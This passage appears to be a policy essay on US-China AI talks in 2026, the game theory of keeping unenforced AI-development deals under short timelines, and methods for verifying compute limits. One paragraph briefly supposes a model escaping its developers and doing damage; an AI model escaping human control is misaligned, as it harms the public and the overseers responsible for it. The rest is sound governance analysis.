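In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said he wanted the United States and China to use the dialogue to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. He also expected the coming leaders' meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes reports that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list these areas of work. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the outlet that cooperation might begin with non-sensitive technical information, though distrust could hinder even that.

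It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. The governments had not announced a separate date for it by November 17, the day before the Shenzhen summit began. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the leaders' meeting on November 19, mentions no session of the dialogue or result from one. In it, Xi again calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

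At the same summit, Trump opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he also acknowledged harmful elements that need careful management, and that China's Foreign Ministry described no specific safety mechanism. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) likewise presents the two leaders' approaches as opposed. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) is more hopeful, but BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and neither government's account, as given here, specifies the guardrails. The article also reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without defining it, and that Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before they met.

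The clearest new result was announced the day after the meeting, when Bessent said on television that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. The scope was uncertain because he first referred to "any military decisions" but then spoke only of "major" actions and operations (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention the pledge. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week later, neither side had explained how it would work.

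Such a pledge is fairly easy to make because neither government wants a machine to start a war by mistake. It could still be valuable in a crisis, but it covers only how armed forces use AI, not what anyone may build. A government could therefore honour it fully while automating AI research as fast as possible.

| Subject | What the two governments agreed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | A dialogue on risks and benefits, with an exchange due in November | A shared agenda, and whether the November exchange took place |
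| Incidents | A direct channel for alerts | Who staffs it, what counts as an incident, what follows an alert |
| Military use | Human involvement, by Bessent's account | Which decisions it covers, how it works, how anyone could check |
| AI development | No limit | Any cap on training, chips or automated research |

### Whether China wants more than the United States does

Chinese officials describe these contacts more warmly than Western commentators do, and ask for more. At a conference in Shanghai in July, before the September summit, Xi called for shared rules and technical standards. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesman welcomed further talks with Washington but insisted that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. A month later, Foreign Minister Wang Yi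 called for work on "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

These statements partly support the view that China is the more willing partner and Trump's refusal is the main obstacle, since he has openly rejected the sort of global rules that Chinese officials propose. But any developer can claim to respect the principle of "human control", and none of these statements proposes a limit on training or research. Xi's message also changed very little between July and November, so it gives little sign that his government grew more afraid as the year went on. China has other reasons to want international rules. It objects to American chip controls, and it would have a large say at the United Nations in writing whatever replaced them.

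The Chinese statements also cover more than one danger. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's account of the September talks includes jointly preventing the misuse and abuse of AI. Misuse by criminals or terrorists threatens both countries, but governments can respond to it by controlling who uses AI, without slowing its development. The two governments therefore have plenty to cooperate on without addressing the race between them. This makes Campbell's narrower path realistic, but it would not necessarily lead to restraint.

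### Why the alarm led to talks and not to limits

The events of 2026 give the third premise some support. Less than three months after the employees' letter, two rival governments agreed to tell each other about serious AI incidents. They agreed on the principle within days of Bessent's proposal. Governments can evidently respond to a new danger within months if the response is small enough.

Fear was probably not the only cause. Bessent was discussing guardrails in May, before the summer's warnings, and the two governments were already improving trade relations. The September summit also gave officials a deadline for having something to announce. Fear seems to have made AI much more prominent in talks already under way, which is a weaker effect than getting two hostile governments to start talking.

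A shortage of time does not explain why they stopped at talks. Neither leader publicly proposed a limit on development that negotiators then failed to finish. When Trump resisted new guardrails in September, he said it was to preserve American leadership. In the interview where he announced the military pledge, Bessent argued that a continued American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. This fear of the rival leads directly to the conclusion that American companies should not slow down.

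The calculation above suggests two possible explanations for the American position. The administration may think the risk of losing control is too low to justify holding back under any terms. Or it may take that risk seriously but expect China to race anyway. Public statements don't settle which is true. More evidence of danger would help in the first case, but in the second the administration would need good reason to believe China would keep a deal.

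Stronger evidence of danger might not be enough even in the first case, because an AI that alarms people usually also impresses them. Suppose an incident raises both governments' estimate of the risk from 20% to 22.5%, and their estimate of the harm from losing the race from 40 to 60. In the table, the trust each needs before it will hold back then rises from 60% to 65%, so a deal becomes slightly harder even though both sides are more frightened. An AI that escaped its own developers and did visible damage at home would probably be better for the chances of a deal than one that broke into a rival's military network, since the second would mostly show how useful such an AI is as a weapon.

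The incident channel could help here, despite its thin terms. If a company lost control of a model, its government could use the channel to warn the other side before that side mistook the event for an attack. The warning would also show that the government took the danger seriously, which its rival could otherwise only guess. But reporting an incident would also reveal what the companies' models can do and how badly they are guarded, so the government has a reason to keep quiet. As long as the two sides have no agreed threshold for an alert, keeping quiet doesn't violate the terms.

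## What a short horizon does to trust and to the incentive to keep a deal

If the American and Chinese governments agreed on a limit, no court or police force could enforce it, so each would keep it only while that served its interests. The best argument that short timelines make restraint harder is that they weaken each side's reasons to keep such a deal. A state that breaks an arms agreement normally suffers for it later, when its rival rearms and refuses to sign anything else. If the race will be over in eighteen months, a state that cheats has little to lose later, and one that cheats and wins may lose nothing at all. A short race also leaves little time for rivals to build trust by making small promises, seeing whether the other side keeps them, and then making bigger ones.

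If this is right, having few parties and conspicuous data centers could make a deal easy to sign without giving anyone a reason to keep it. But the harm from a short horizon depends less on how many months are left than on how often the parties can check on each other in that time.

### Why rivals keep deals that nobody enforces

*The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) gives the standard account, using a game called the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the book's example, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, so in a single round both defect and get 1 point each instead of 3.

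Players who will probably meet again have a reason to cooperate now, because the other may stop cooperating if they defect. Axelrod calls this the shadow of the future. Suppose one player cooperates at first and then copies the other's previous move, and each round counts for 90% as much as the one before. The other player then gets 30 points in total by always cooperating and 14 by always defecting. If each round counts for only 30% as much as the one before, always cooperating gets 4.3 points and always defecting gets 5.4. If these percentages are the chance of another round, the players expect ten rounds in the first case and fewer than one and a half in the second.

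Cooperation does not require friendship. In the First World War, soldiers in opposing trenches often avoided shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same, against their commanders' orders. Axelrod attributes this to the same small units facing each other for long periods. In mobile fighting, a unit kept meeting new enemies and had no reason to expect them to return its restraint.

In this account, the number of rounds matters rather than the amount of time. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on price-fixing describes the relevant delay as the time between one firm's cheating and the others' response. A year could therefore contain four rounds or twelve, depending on how fast the parties catch cheating.

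### How many parties a short deal can hold

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) extends this reasoning to more than two parties. Written for the European Commission, it examines when competing firms can keep prices high without a formal agreement. Competition authorities want such cooperation to fail, but anyone designing an AI agreement can use the same analysis to help cooperation last.

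Suppose *N* parties share equally a gain worth 1 in each round, and there is always a chance *d* of another round. A party that keeps the deal expects

(1/*N*) × (1 + *d* + *d*² + …) = 1/[*N*(1 − *d*)].

A cheat takes the whole gain of 1 once, cooperation ends, and it gets nothing afterwards. Keeping the deal is at least as good as cheating if

*N* ≤ 1/(1 − *d*).

The right-hand side is the expected number of rounds left, counting the current one. If we call that number *T*, the condition is *N* ≤ *T*, so a deal among five parties needs at least five expected rounds.

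A round is the time the other parties need to detect cheating and respond. If 12 months remain and detection and response take three months, there are four rounds, so the deal can hold at most four parties. If they take one month, it can hold up to twelve.

| Expected months left | Most parties if detection takes 6 months | 3 months | 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | No deal | 2 | 6 |
| 12 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
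| 24 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 120 | 20 | 40 | 120 |

These numbers are an illustration, and real deals could be stronger or weaker. A short timeline reduces the number of parties, which makes a deal easier to keep, but it also reduces the number of rounds, which makes it harder. The deal gets easier to keep overall only if the number of parties falls faster than the number of rounds. For example, an early world might have 15 developers and three years left, and a late one 50 developers and fifteen years left. If detecting a violation takes three months, the deal fails in the early world, which has 12 rounds for 15 parties, and holds in the late world, which has 60 rounds for 50 parties.

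A pact between Washington and Beijing has two parties however long the timeline is, so a shorter timeline would reduce the number of rounds with no offsetting benefit.

Faster detection of cheating can offset a shorter horizon. In the two-state model in Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the incentive to keep a deal depends on the detection delay multiplied by the rate at which states discount the future. If a shorter horizon doubles that rate, halving the delay fully offsets the change.

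Speed helps less if it leads to mistakes. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two firms that cannot tell a rival's secret price cut from a fall in demand. Suppose the firms end their cooperation permanently after the first suspicious result. If demand collapses in a quarter of rounds, cooperation requires a horizon of three rounds instead of two. If demand collapses in half of them, no horizon is long enough. Firms can instead punish for a limited time and then resume cooperating, but a six-month punishment would take up half of a one-year race.

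The deal also needs more rounds if the shares are unequal. A party that gets a share *s* of the gain will keep the deal only if *T*, the expected number of rounds, is at least 1/*s*. If China got a quarter of the benefit of a two-party deal, it would need four expected rounds, rather than the two it would need under an equal split. The United States, with three quarters, would need only one and a third, so the minimum horizon depends on the party with the smaller share.

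Axelrod suggests splitting a large bargain into small stages to make the most of whatever time there is. After the 1973 war, Henry Kissinger arranged for Israel to withdraw from the Sinai in steps matched to Egyptian moves towards normal relations, so each side risked little at any one step. Ivaldi and colleagues describe the opposite tactic, in which the American government bought vaccines in bulk so that suppliers would compete rarely and for a lot of money, which tempts them to undercut each other. A limit on AI that allowed one huge training run a year would create the same temptation. Allowing smaller steps would be better, but only if the parties can check each one before the next begins.

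All of this assumes that restraint brings some benefit in every round, which may be wrong for AI. Much of the benefit would be avoiding a disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players get 2 points each per round if they both cut corners and 1 each if they both play safe. Playing safe can be the better choice only because cutting corners adds to a player's risk of losing everything at the end. Over the whole game, players who both play safe expect 59 points, and those who both cut corners expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Playing safe is therefore better for both only if the risk exceeds about 13%. Two governments that thought the risk was lower would have no reason to keep a deal, however many rounds were left.

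### When one breach can win the race

The simple condition also assumes that a cheat gains only one round's benefit. In an AI race, it might gain a lead that nobody can ever close. Let *M* be the months left and *L* the months needed to catch a cheat. Let *h* be the chance that each undetected month gives the cheat a decisive lead, and let that lead be worth *P* months of the total gain from restraint. Keeping the deal is then worth *M*/*N*, and cheating is worth *L* + *hLP*, so the condition becomes

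*N* ≤ *M* / [*L*(1 + *hP*)].

If each month of secret cheating has a 10% chance of winning a prize worth 50 months of restraint, 1 + *hP* is 6, and every limit in the table falls to a sixth of its previous value. With 12 months left, a deal with one-month detection can hold among at most two parties instead of twelve, and a deal with three-month detection can't hold at all. For two parties to keep a deal with three-month detection, they would need an expected 36 months left.

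Fearon describes the same problem in civil wars. Two factions may agree to share power, but if one of them seizes the state, it can destroy or permanently weaken the other, which makes the threat to retaliate worthless. In this respect, an AI agreement would be more like a power-sharing deal than a trade treaty, whose members can nearly always retaliate.

Ivaldi and colleagues also consider a prize that a firm might win without cheating. Each round, there is some chance that one of two firms makes an invention that drives the other out of the market. If that chance is 25%, the firms need three rounds instead of two to sustain cooperation, and at 50% they cannot sustain it. The size of the prize makes no difference, because undercutting a rival's price doesn't make a firm more inventive. But cheating on an AI limit would mean doing research that might win the race, so the size of the prize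 matters a great deal. So does the research that a deal still allows, because a breakthrough there could end the deal even if everyone kept it.

Both *h* and *P* are guesses, and people who expect a slow takeoff will choose much lower values. If more capable AI soon runs short of chips for its experiments, as Davidson suspects, a month of secret work will seldom be decisive. A cheat that fears losing control of its own AI will also value the prize less. A slow takeoff lengthens the horizon too, because rivals would still deal with each other for years after AI reached human level and could punish a breach through trade or other means. Even a deal signed a year before human-level AI could then have plenty of rounds left. The argument against short timelines therefore depends on a fast takeoff following them.

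### An end that everyone can see coming

A deal is more likely to fail if everyone knows when it will stop being useful. In the last round, nobody has future cooperation to lose, so everybody cheats. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Axelrod accepts this for a game of known length, but points out that players in most real situations don't know which meeting will be the last.

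The same thing can happen some time before the end. Suppose five parties all expect the race to end in exactly 24 months, and a breach takes three months to detect. They have eight rounds, which would be enough if the deal could last to the end. But with 15 months to go they will have only five left, and the deal will fail soon afterwards. If they all foresee this, they now have only about three rounds of cooperation to lose, which is too few for five parties, so the deal fails at once.

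Uncertainty about AI timelines protects a deal from last-round effects. Fearon attaches little importance to these effects because small changes to the model, such as some doubt about the final date, can restore cooperation. Forecasters disagree by years about when AI will be able to do all AI research, so there is plenty of doubt. The protection is weaker if one party knows more than the others. A company that has seen its own unreleased models may realise that the race will end in three months while its rivals still expect a year. It would then have reason to cheat while they still thought the deal was safe.

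A deal also becomes harder to keep over time because each breach becomes more dangerous. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two countries that have to pay for enough monitoring to deter secret work. As the pause goes on, a country has less time to respond to its rival's secret advance, so the monitoring has to become more intensive. In the main example, cooperating after 18 months is worth 1.044 to a country, net of monitoring costs, compared with 1 for staying out of the deal. By month 24, the necessary monitoring has risen by about a quarter and cooperating is worth only 0.699. Cooperation lasts until almost month 32 if monitoring costs half as much, and never begins if it costs twice as much. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that monitoring good enough for the first year of a pause may be inadequate in the second.

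### Why a short future can speed up the bargaining

A short horizon makes a deal harder to keep, but it can make one easier to reach. States first have to agree on terms, and there are usually many possible terms that would leave both better off. In Fearon's model, there are two possible deals, each side prefers a different one, and whichever side gives in first gets the worse terms. Better terms are worth a long wait if the deal will last for decades, but if it will matter for only a year or two, waiting uses up most of what there is to gain.

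In Fearon's example, the better terms are worth 20% more than the worse ones, and states discount the future by 10% a year. The two sides then take a year to agree, on average, in the slowest outcome the model allows. If we read the 10% as the yearly chance that the deal will stop mattering, the horizon is ten years. With a horizon of two years, the average delay falls to about ten weeks.

This supports the hopeful view, but less than it seems to. The delay is a tenth of the horizon in both cases, so a shorter race leaves the same fraction of its time for the deal itself. When the terms matter more and neither side knows how badly the other needs a deal, the delay rises to about 30% of the horizon. (Fearon gives a figure more than three times as large, but his formula averages the times at which the more stubborn side would give in, and the deal comes when the less stubborn side gives in.)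 Jobs such as installing monitoring equipment don't get quicker when there is less time to negotiate.

Trade talks show how much reaching a deal depends on a believable deadline. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the key concessions only just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress expired in 1967. In the Uruguay Round, two rounds later, the United States and Europe let such a deadline pass while each waited for the other to yield on farm subsidies. The arrival of powerful AI should make a good deadline because nobody can vote to postpone it, but its date is unknown. If a government privately expects powerful AI in 2032, its rival's expectation of 2028 won't lead it to make concessions.

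A side that expects its position to improve has another reason to delay a deal. In 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American arms production indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. American officials who think chip controls will widen their lead could reason the same way today. A short timeline weakens the case for waiting because it leaves less time for the controls to work. But if those officials expect to win the race with their existing lead, a short timeline makes a deal look unnecessary.

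If the time horizon is too short, or monitoring too poor, serious bargaining may not start. Fearon expects governments in that position to discuss how monitoring could work, sign vague agreements for political reasons, or not negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union did little serious bargaining over arms in the 1950s, when neither could monitor the other well. The vague results of the 2026 talks between the United States and China fit this pattern, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the United States didn't want a limit.

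A short race is thus most promising when it is short enough to discourage stubborn bargaining but still has enough rounds to keep the parties honest. With a decisive prize of the size assumed above, a deal between two parties holds only if the race is expected to last at least three years when cheating takes three months to detect, or one year when it takes a month. Faster detection therefore makes deals possible at the short horizons where governments have most reason to settle quickly.

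### Earning trust in small steps

A government may want a deal but doubt that its rival does. The rival's assurances can't settle the matter, because a government that planned to cheat would offer the same ones. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that states can overcome this problem with costly signals, which are acts expensive or risky enough that an insincere state would not take them. These signals work if trustworthy states will take bigger risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones.

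Other scholars think states can never rely on such signals and have to assume the worst about each other. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, had people play out Kydd's model in a laboratory, and the signals changed behaviour in the direction the model predicts. This is useful evidence that the mechanism works, although the participants didn't risk losing a war if they trusted the wrong player.

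In a 1962 book, the psychologist Charles Osgood turned the idea into a programme in which a state makes a series of conciliatory moves on its own, announces each one publicly, and invites the other side to reply. According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, the moves had to be small and reversible enough not to endanger the state's security. John F. Kennedy knew the book when he made his first move in June 1963, announcing that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Eight weeks later, American, Soviet and British ministers signed a treaty banning such tests.

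Eight weeks would be fast enough for almost any AI timeline, but Kennedy's move quickly ended a long negotiation, which is easier than starting one. Fearon notes that the two superpowers had by then been bargaining over a complete test ban for six years. They were stuck on how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow, and the partial ban avoided that dispute because each side could detect atmospheric tests by itself.

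The number of steps depends on how likely an insincere rival is to take them too. Suppose a sincere government takes every step, and an insincere one takes each step with some fixed probability. In the last section's calculation, a government needed 60% confidence in its rival to hold back, or 80% if it feared defeat more.

| Chance that an insincere rival also takes a step | Steps to go from 30% to 60% trust | From 10% to 60% | From 10% to 80% |
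|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 12 | 17 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 25% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5% | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Osgood's small, reversible moves belong near the top of the table, because a bluffer loses little by making them. Twelve steps take three years if each takes three months to carry out and check, and one year if each takes a month. The real number of steps is probably higher, because a rival that has bluffed once is likely to bluff again, and its later steps then reveal less.

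### Whether one large gesture could replace many small ones

The bottom row of the table suggests a shortcut, doing one thing that a bluffer would almost never do. Suppose a sincere government gains 100 from a deal, a bluffer gains 40 by tricking its rival into holding back, and each thinks a gesture has an even chance of working. The sincere government would give up as much as 50 to make the gesture, and the bluffer as much as 20. A gesture that requires giving up between 20 and 50 is therefore convincing.

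This can fail when the prize is decisive. If tricking the rival would win the whole race, it might be worth 120 to the bluffer, which would then accept a loss of up to 60. No gesture that a sincere government would be willing to make would deter the bluffer, so Kydd's condition fails. A fast takeoff therefore weakens trust in the same way it weakens the incentive to keep a deal.

A sincere government can get around this by choosing a gesture that would hurt a bluffer more. Money is a poor choice because a given sum costs both the same. Research time is better, since a government that means to hold back anyway has less use for it. For example, the United States could have its leading companies stop using their largest clusters for AI research for two months and let China confirm it. If a sincere government would lose 30 by doing this and a bluffer would lose 70, the gesture would be convincing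 even with the larger prize.

Such a gesture would mean more in a short race, because two months is a sixth of a one-year race but less than 2% of a ten-year one. It would also be more dangerous, because American companies would give up more than a quarter of their average seven-month lead. China has no lead to give up, so its best gesture would probably be openness, such as letting foreign experts see what its largest data centers are doing.

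A well-known Cold War example suggests some caution about making a large gesture without preparation. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for the West to do the same. This did much to convince Western governments that he was serious. But he had already been in power for almost four years, and a year earlier he had signed the missile treaty, which provided for mutual inspections. One large gesture can probably replace a long series of small ones, but only if the other side can confirm it. Western governments could count the tanks leaving Eastern Europe. It is harder to confirm that research at a data center has stopped and not just moved elsewhere.

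## How long it takes to build verification

An inspector who finds a data center idle still has to check that the work hasn't moved elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits verification into two tasks: checking that a country uses its declared compute as it claims, and checking that it has no large undeclared compute. Suppose a company declares that in March 60% of the chips at one site served customers and 40% ran safety tests. Inspectors need to know that those jobs ran, that the rules allowed them, and that they used all the chip time at the site. They also need to know that the company has no other site.

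Monitoring devices installed in known data centers cannot detect hidden ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that the search for hidden sites will be the first part of a verification scheme to fail as violations require fewer chips. Small sites look like ordinary buildings, employ few people and leave few records. Epoch AI's survey of large data centers has located only about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though Epoch's ownership data link more than three quarters of the total to a company. Governments could locate more, since the survey relied on public sources and excluded smaller sites.

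Tracking new chips from the factory makes hidden chips easier to find, because only those sold before tracking began can be hidden. The world's stock of chips grows so fast that if governments started tracking a year before signing a deal, they would have 60 to 70% of it on record when they signed. The number of untracked chips would stay the same instead of growing.

### Six ways to check

Baker and colleagues describe six methods for verifying compliance. They think that each could work on its own if fully developed, and that a good scheme would combine several.

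| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected log of what it ran | Current chips may not withstand a state's attack |
| Network taps | Devices on the cables record the data that chips exchange, for comparison with the declared jobs | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
| Sensors | Power meters show how hard the chips worked, and a trusted computer re-runs samples to see whether the declared jobs account for it | Someone has to build a computer that both sides trust |
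| Whistleblowers | Legal protection and rewards encourage staff to report breaches | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Third parties cannot easily check the evidence |

Verification methods that rely on people need little preparation. According to Baker and colleagues, a determined state could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Their analysis covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. That fits today's frontier projects, but the same capabilities will need fewer chips each year.

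### Checking the work without reading the secrets

Most of the engineering effort goes into letting a rival check a data center without learning what is in it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that sits on every cable between the data center and the outside world. It computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, of each piece of data that passes. The hash changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the contents. The inspecting state receives only the hashes, and the operator has to store the data.

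Later, the inspecting state picks some hashes at random. The operator sends the matching data to a sealed facility, where computers repeat the work and report only whether the result matches and whether the work followed the rules. Neither side has to trust the other's chips. A passive optical splitter on the inspector's cable lets the operator confirm that only hashes are leaving.

The inspector has to repeat only a small part of the work. If an operator has falsified a share *p* of its records, *k* random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, however large the site is. About 300 checks give a 95% chance of catching an operator that falsifies 1% of its records, and 3,200 checks give a 96% chance if it falsifies 0.1%. At a site with 100,000 chips, 0.1% is roughly 100 chips' worth of work.

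The equipment should also be cheap. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps at the edge of a data center would have an upfront cost below 0.01% of the cost of the site. Taps on the much faster connections inside it would probably have to be installed gradually. Edge taps stop an operator from sending out the results of secret work, but they do not directly stop the work. Someone also has to guard the building so that nobody lays an untapped cable.

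Power meters reveal less to the inspector and are simpler to install. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tested power metering on one Nvidia H200 chip. A probe outside the chip recorded its power draw in 930 five-second samples while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. A detector distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not encountered before. The experimenters also disguised training as inference in four ways. For three of the four, a detector prepared only for the other disguises still caught training at least 99% of the time.

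This is better than experts expected. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought a state could probably defeat such meters by making its training about 20% less efficient. But they were considering governments willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating, and four disguises on a single chip are a much weaker test. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the harder case of one meter for a whole facility. In the model, power draw rises and falls at a regular frequency during training but not during inference.

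Telling training from inference would help enforce a ban on large training runs, but it would do less for an agreement on pacing. A company whose AI systems do its research spends much of its compute on inference, and serving customers also uses inference. Inspectors would have to examine samples of the work itself to tell these uses apart, which takes longer to prepare for.

### Lead times

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long each measure would take to prepare. The table adds the date each would be ready if serious work began in January 2027. The figure for network taps comes instead from *Verification for International AI Governance*, in which Harack, Trager and colleagues think that designing, building and installing devices outside the chips could take as little as several months.

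| Measure | Estimated lead time | Ready | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, with inspectors to count them | Under 1 year | 2027 | Needs no new technology |
| Switching sites off and checking that they stay off | Under 1 year | 2027 | Needs no new technology |
| Limits on data flow between small groups of chips | Under 1 year | 2027 | Needs small changes to existing equipment |
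| Network taps | Several months at best | 2027 at best | Detailed designs and an early pilot |
| Power metering, with some access to code | Under 2 years | By the end of 2028 | Works on a single chip |
| Re-running samples of work | 1 to 5 years | 2028 to 2032 | Pilot on one rack of chips |
| Chips that report their location | 2 to 4 years | 2029 to 2031 | Existing chips may be too easy to tamper with |
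| Secure processors that monitor what chips do | 2 to 5 years | 2029 to 2032 | Needs mass production of new hardware |

Forecasts of when AI research will be automated span the same years. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, only measures that take less than a year could be ready. If the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic are right about 2028, power metering might be ready just in time, and so might re-running if its development goes well. METR's simple forecast of 2032 would leave time for everything in the table.

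Harack and colleagues reach a similar result for agreements as a whole. They judge that states could not yet verify a deal regulating what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps within "a few years". They deliberately use pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss, and that the agreement has to cover secret military uses. A deal limited to large commercial sites might therefore need less time.

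Verification could also be delayed because some measures depend on others. Re-running samples requires a sealed facility that both sides have inspected, and taps are useful only at a site with a guarded perimeter. New chips also take time to replace old ones. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could have verification working sooner by fitting a secure processor in a tamper-proof case beside existing chips, which would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

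The estimates date from November 2024, so measures with a lead time under two years could have been ready by now. Most are still designs or small pilots, because the lead time begins only when enough people start working on them.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers which measures governments could install securely with one year of preparation. Limiting data flow is feasible, re-running samples of a model's output is probably feasible, and regularly erasing the memory of AI servers may be impractical. The stricter versions of these measures might slow AI development for a year or more, and governments could use that time to prepare more durable ones. But the measures depend on how developers train AI today, so they may no longer work once AI systems can quickly invent new training methods. Short timelines therefore leave less time to build verification, and a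 fast takeoff could make existing verification obsolete.

### A field of about fifty people

IFP reports that, even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. About 26 times as many employees signed the July letter asking for tools to pace AI. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya describes the first workshop on verifying AI treaties, which about 40 people attended. They largely agreed on a first version to build, but Cankaya found the field short of money and skilled people, including chip designers, network engineers and cryptographers.

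The workshop's participants also found almost nobody in mainland China working on treaty verification. This matters because each side has to be sure that the other has not hidden a flaw in the equipment. Even if American engineers finished a perfect device in 2027, the Chinese government would need its own experts to take it apart, test it and propose changes.

Some practical work has begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with re-running computations on a rack of H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including the failures. These attacks are essential because a device that works when everyone cooperates may be useless against a state that is trying to defeat it.

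IFP wants the US government and industry to form a consortium that would set targets, fund teams and give them hardware to test. A suitable cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars. For comparison, Anthropic spent about $50 million on compute and infrastructure every eleven hours in the third quarter of 2026. IFP also proposes a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated. The consortium would then coordinate construction of a complete data center that outsiders can verify, while DARPA and the National Science Foundation would pay for prototypes and basic research.

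More money would probably shorten the lead times a lot, because few people are working on the problem and many tasks could be done at once. It would speed up testing and installation less, because they can't start until the design is done.

### Why politics adds to the delay

Even with good equipment, governments must decide how much to let a rival see. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain that this makes arms control rare, because a state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a war. A deal is possible only if the rival can safely allow enough access to reassure the other side.

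*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this to data centers. A monitor checking the size of a training run might want to see how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. From that information, it could also learn how fast the country can expand its computing power, which sites do military work, and how a leading company trains its models.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that the severity of this problem depends on how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how far the technology is built into ordinary industry. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has no civilian use. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who examines one may learn valuable trade secrets. Daley places AI between these cases. A large cluster of chips is easy to spot, but the same chips can serve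 customers and an intelligence agency on the same day.

The hashes and sealed facilities described above are meant to avoid this trade-off, since the inspecting state would learn little beyond whether the operator complied. IFP also mentions that an AI system trusted by both sides could read everything, report only whether a breach occurred, and then have its memory wiped. Daley considers it unproven that any such system could keep secrets from a hostile state. He also points out that better AI can extract more from harmless-looking records, including those a rival stored years earlier. A government deciding what to disclose in 2027 therefore has to consider what its rival's AI might infer from it in 2030.

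Governments also have to agree on how much doubt they can accept, which is as much a political question as a technical one. In the 1963 dispute over inspections for a complete nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from a scientific calculation. Opponents of the ban argued that the Soviet Union could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but its practicality depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction.

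The same argument could hold up an AI agreement for a long time. Someone can always describe a slightly smaller hidden cluster or a cleverer disguise and demand stricter checks. Stricter checks expose more secrets, which makes the other side less willing to accept them. Daley suggests that experts from both countries should test equipment together before negotiators take positions, so they at least agree on what it can detect. An international group of scientists set a precedent by developing methods for verifying a complete test ban, but its work took two decades. Daley therefore proposes short rounds of testing, which could start unofficially.

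### Using access in place of technology

Governments could begin verification sooner if they accepted more intrusive inspections. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace missing technology, and that states could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and read the code that a data center is running. If they still cannot tell what some chips are doing, they can have the operator switch those chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort for any site under inspection, because the operator can cut power to all its chips from one place.

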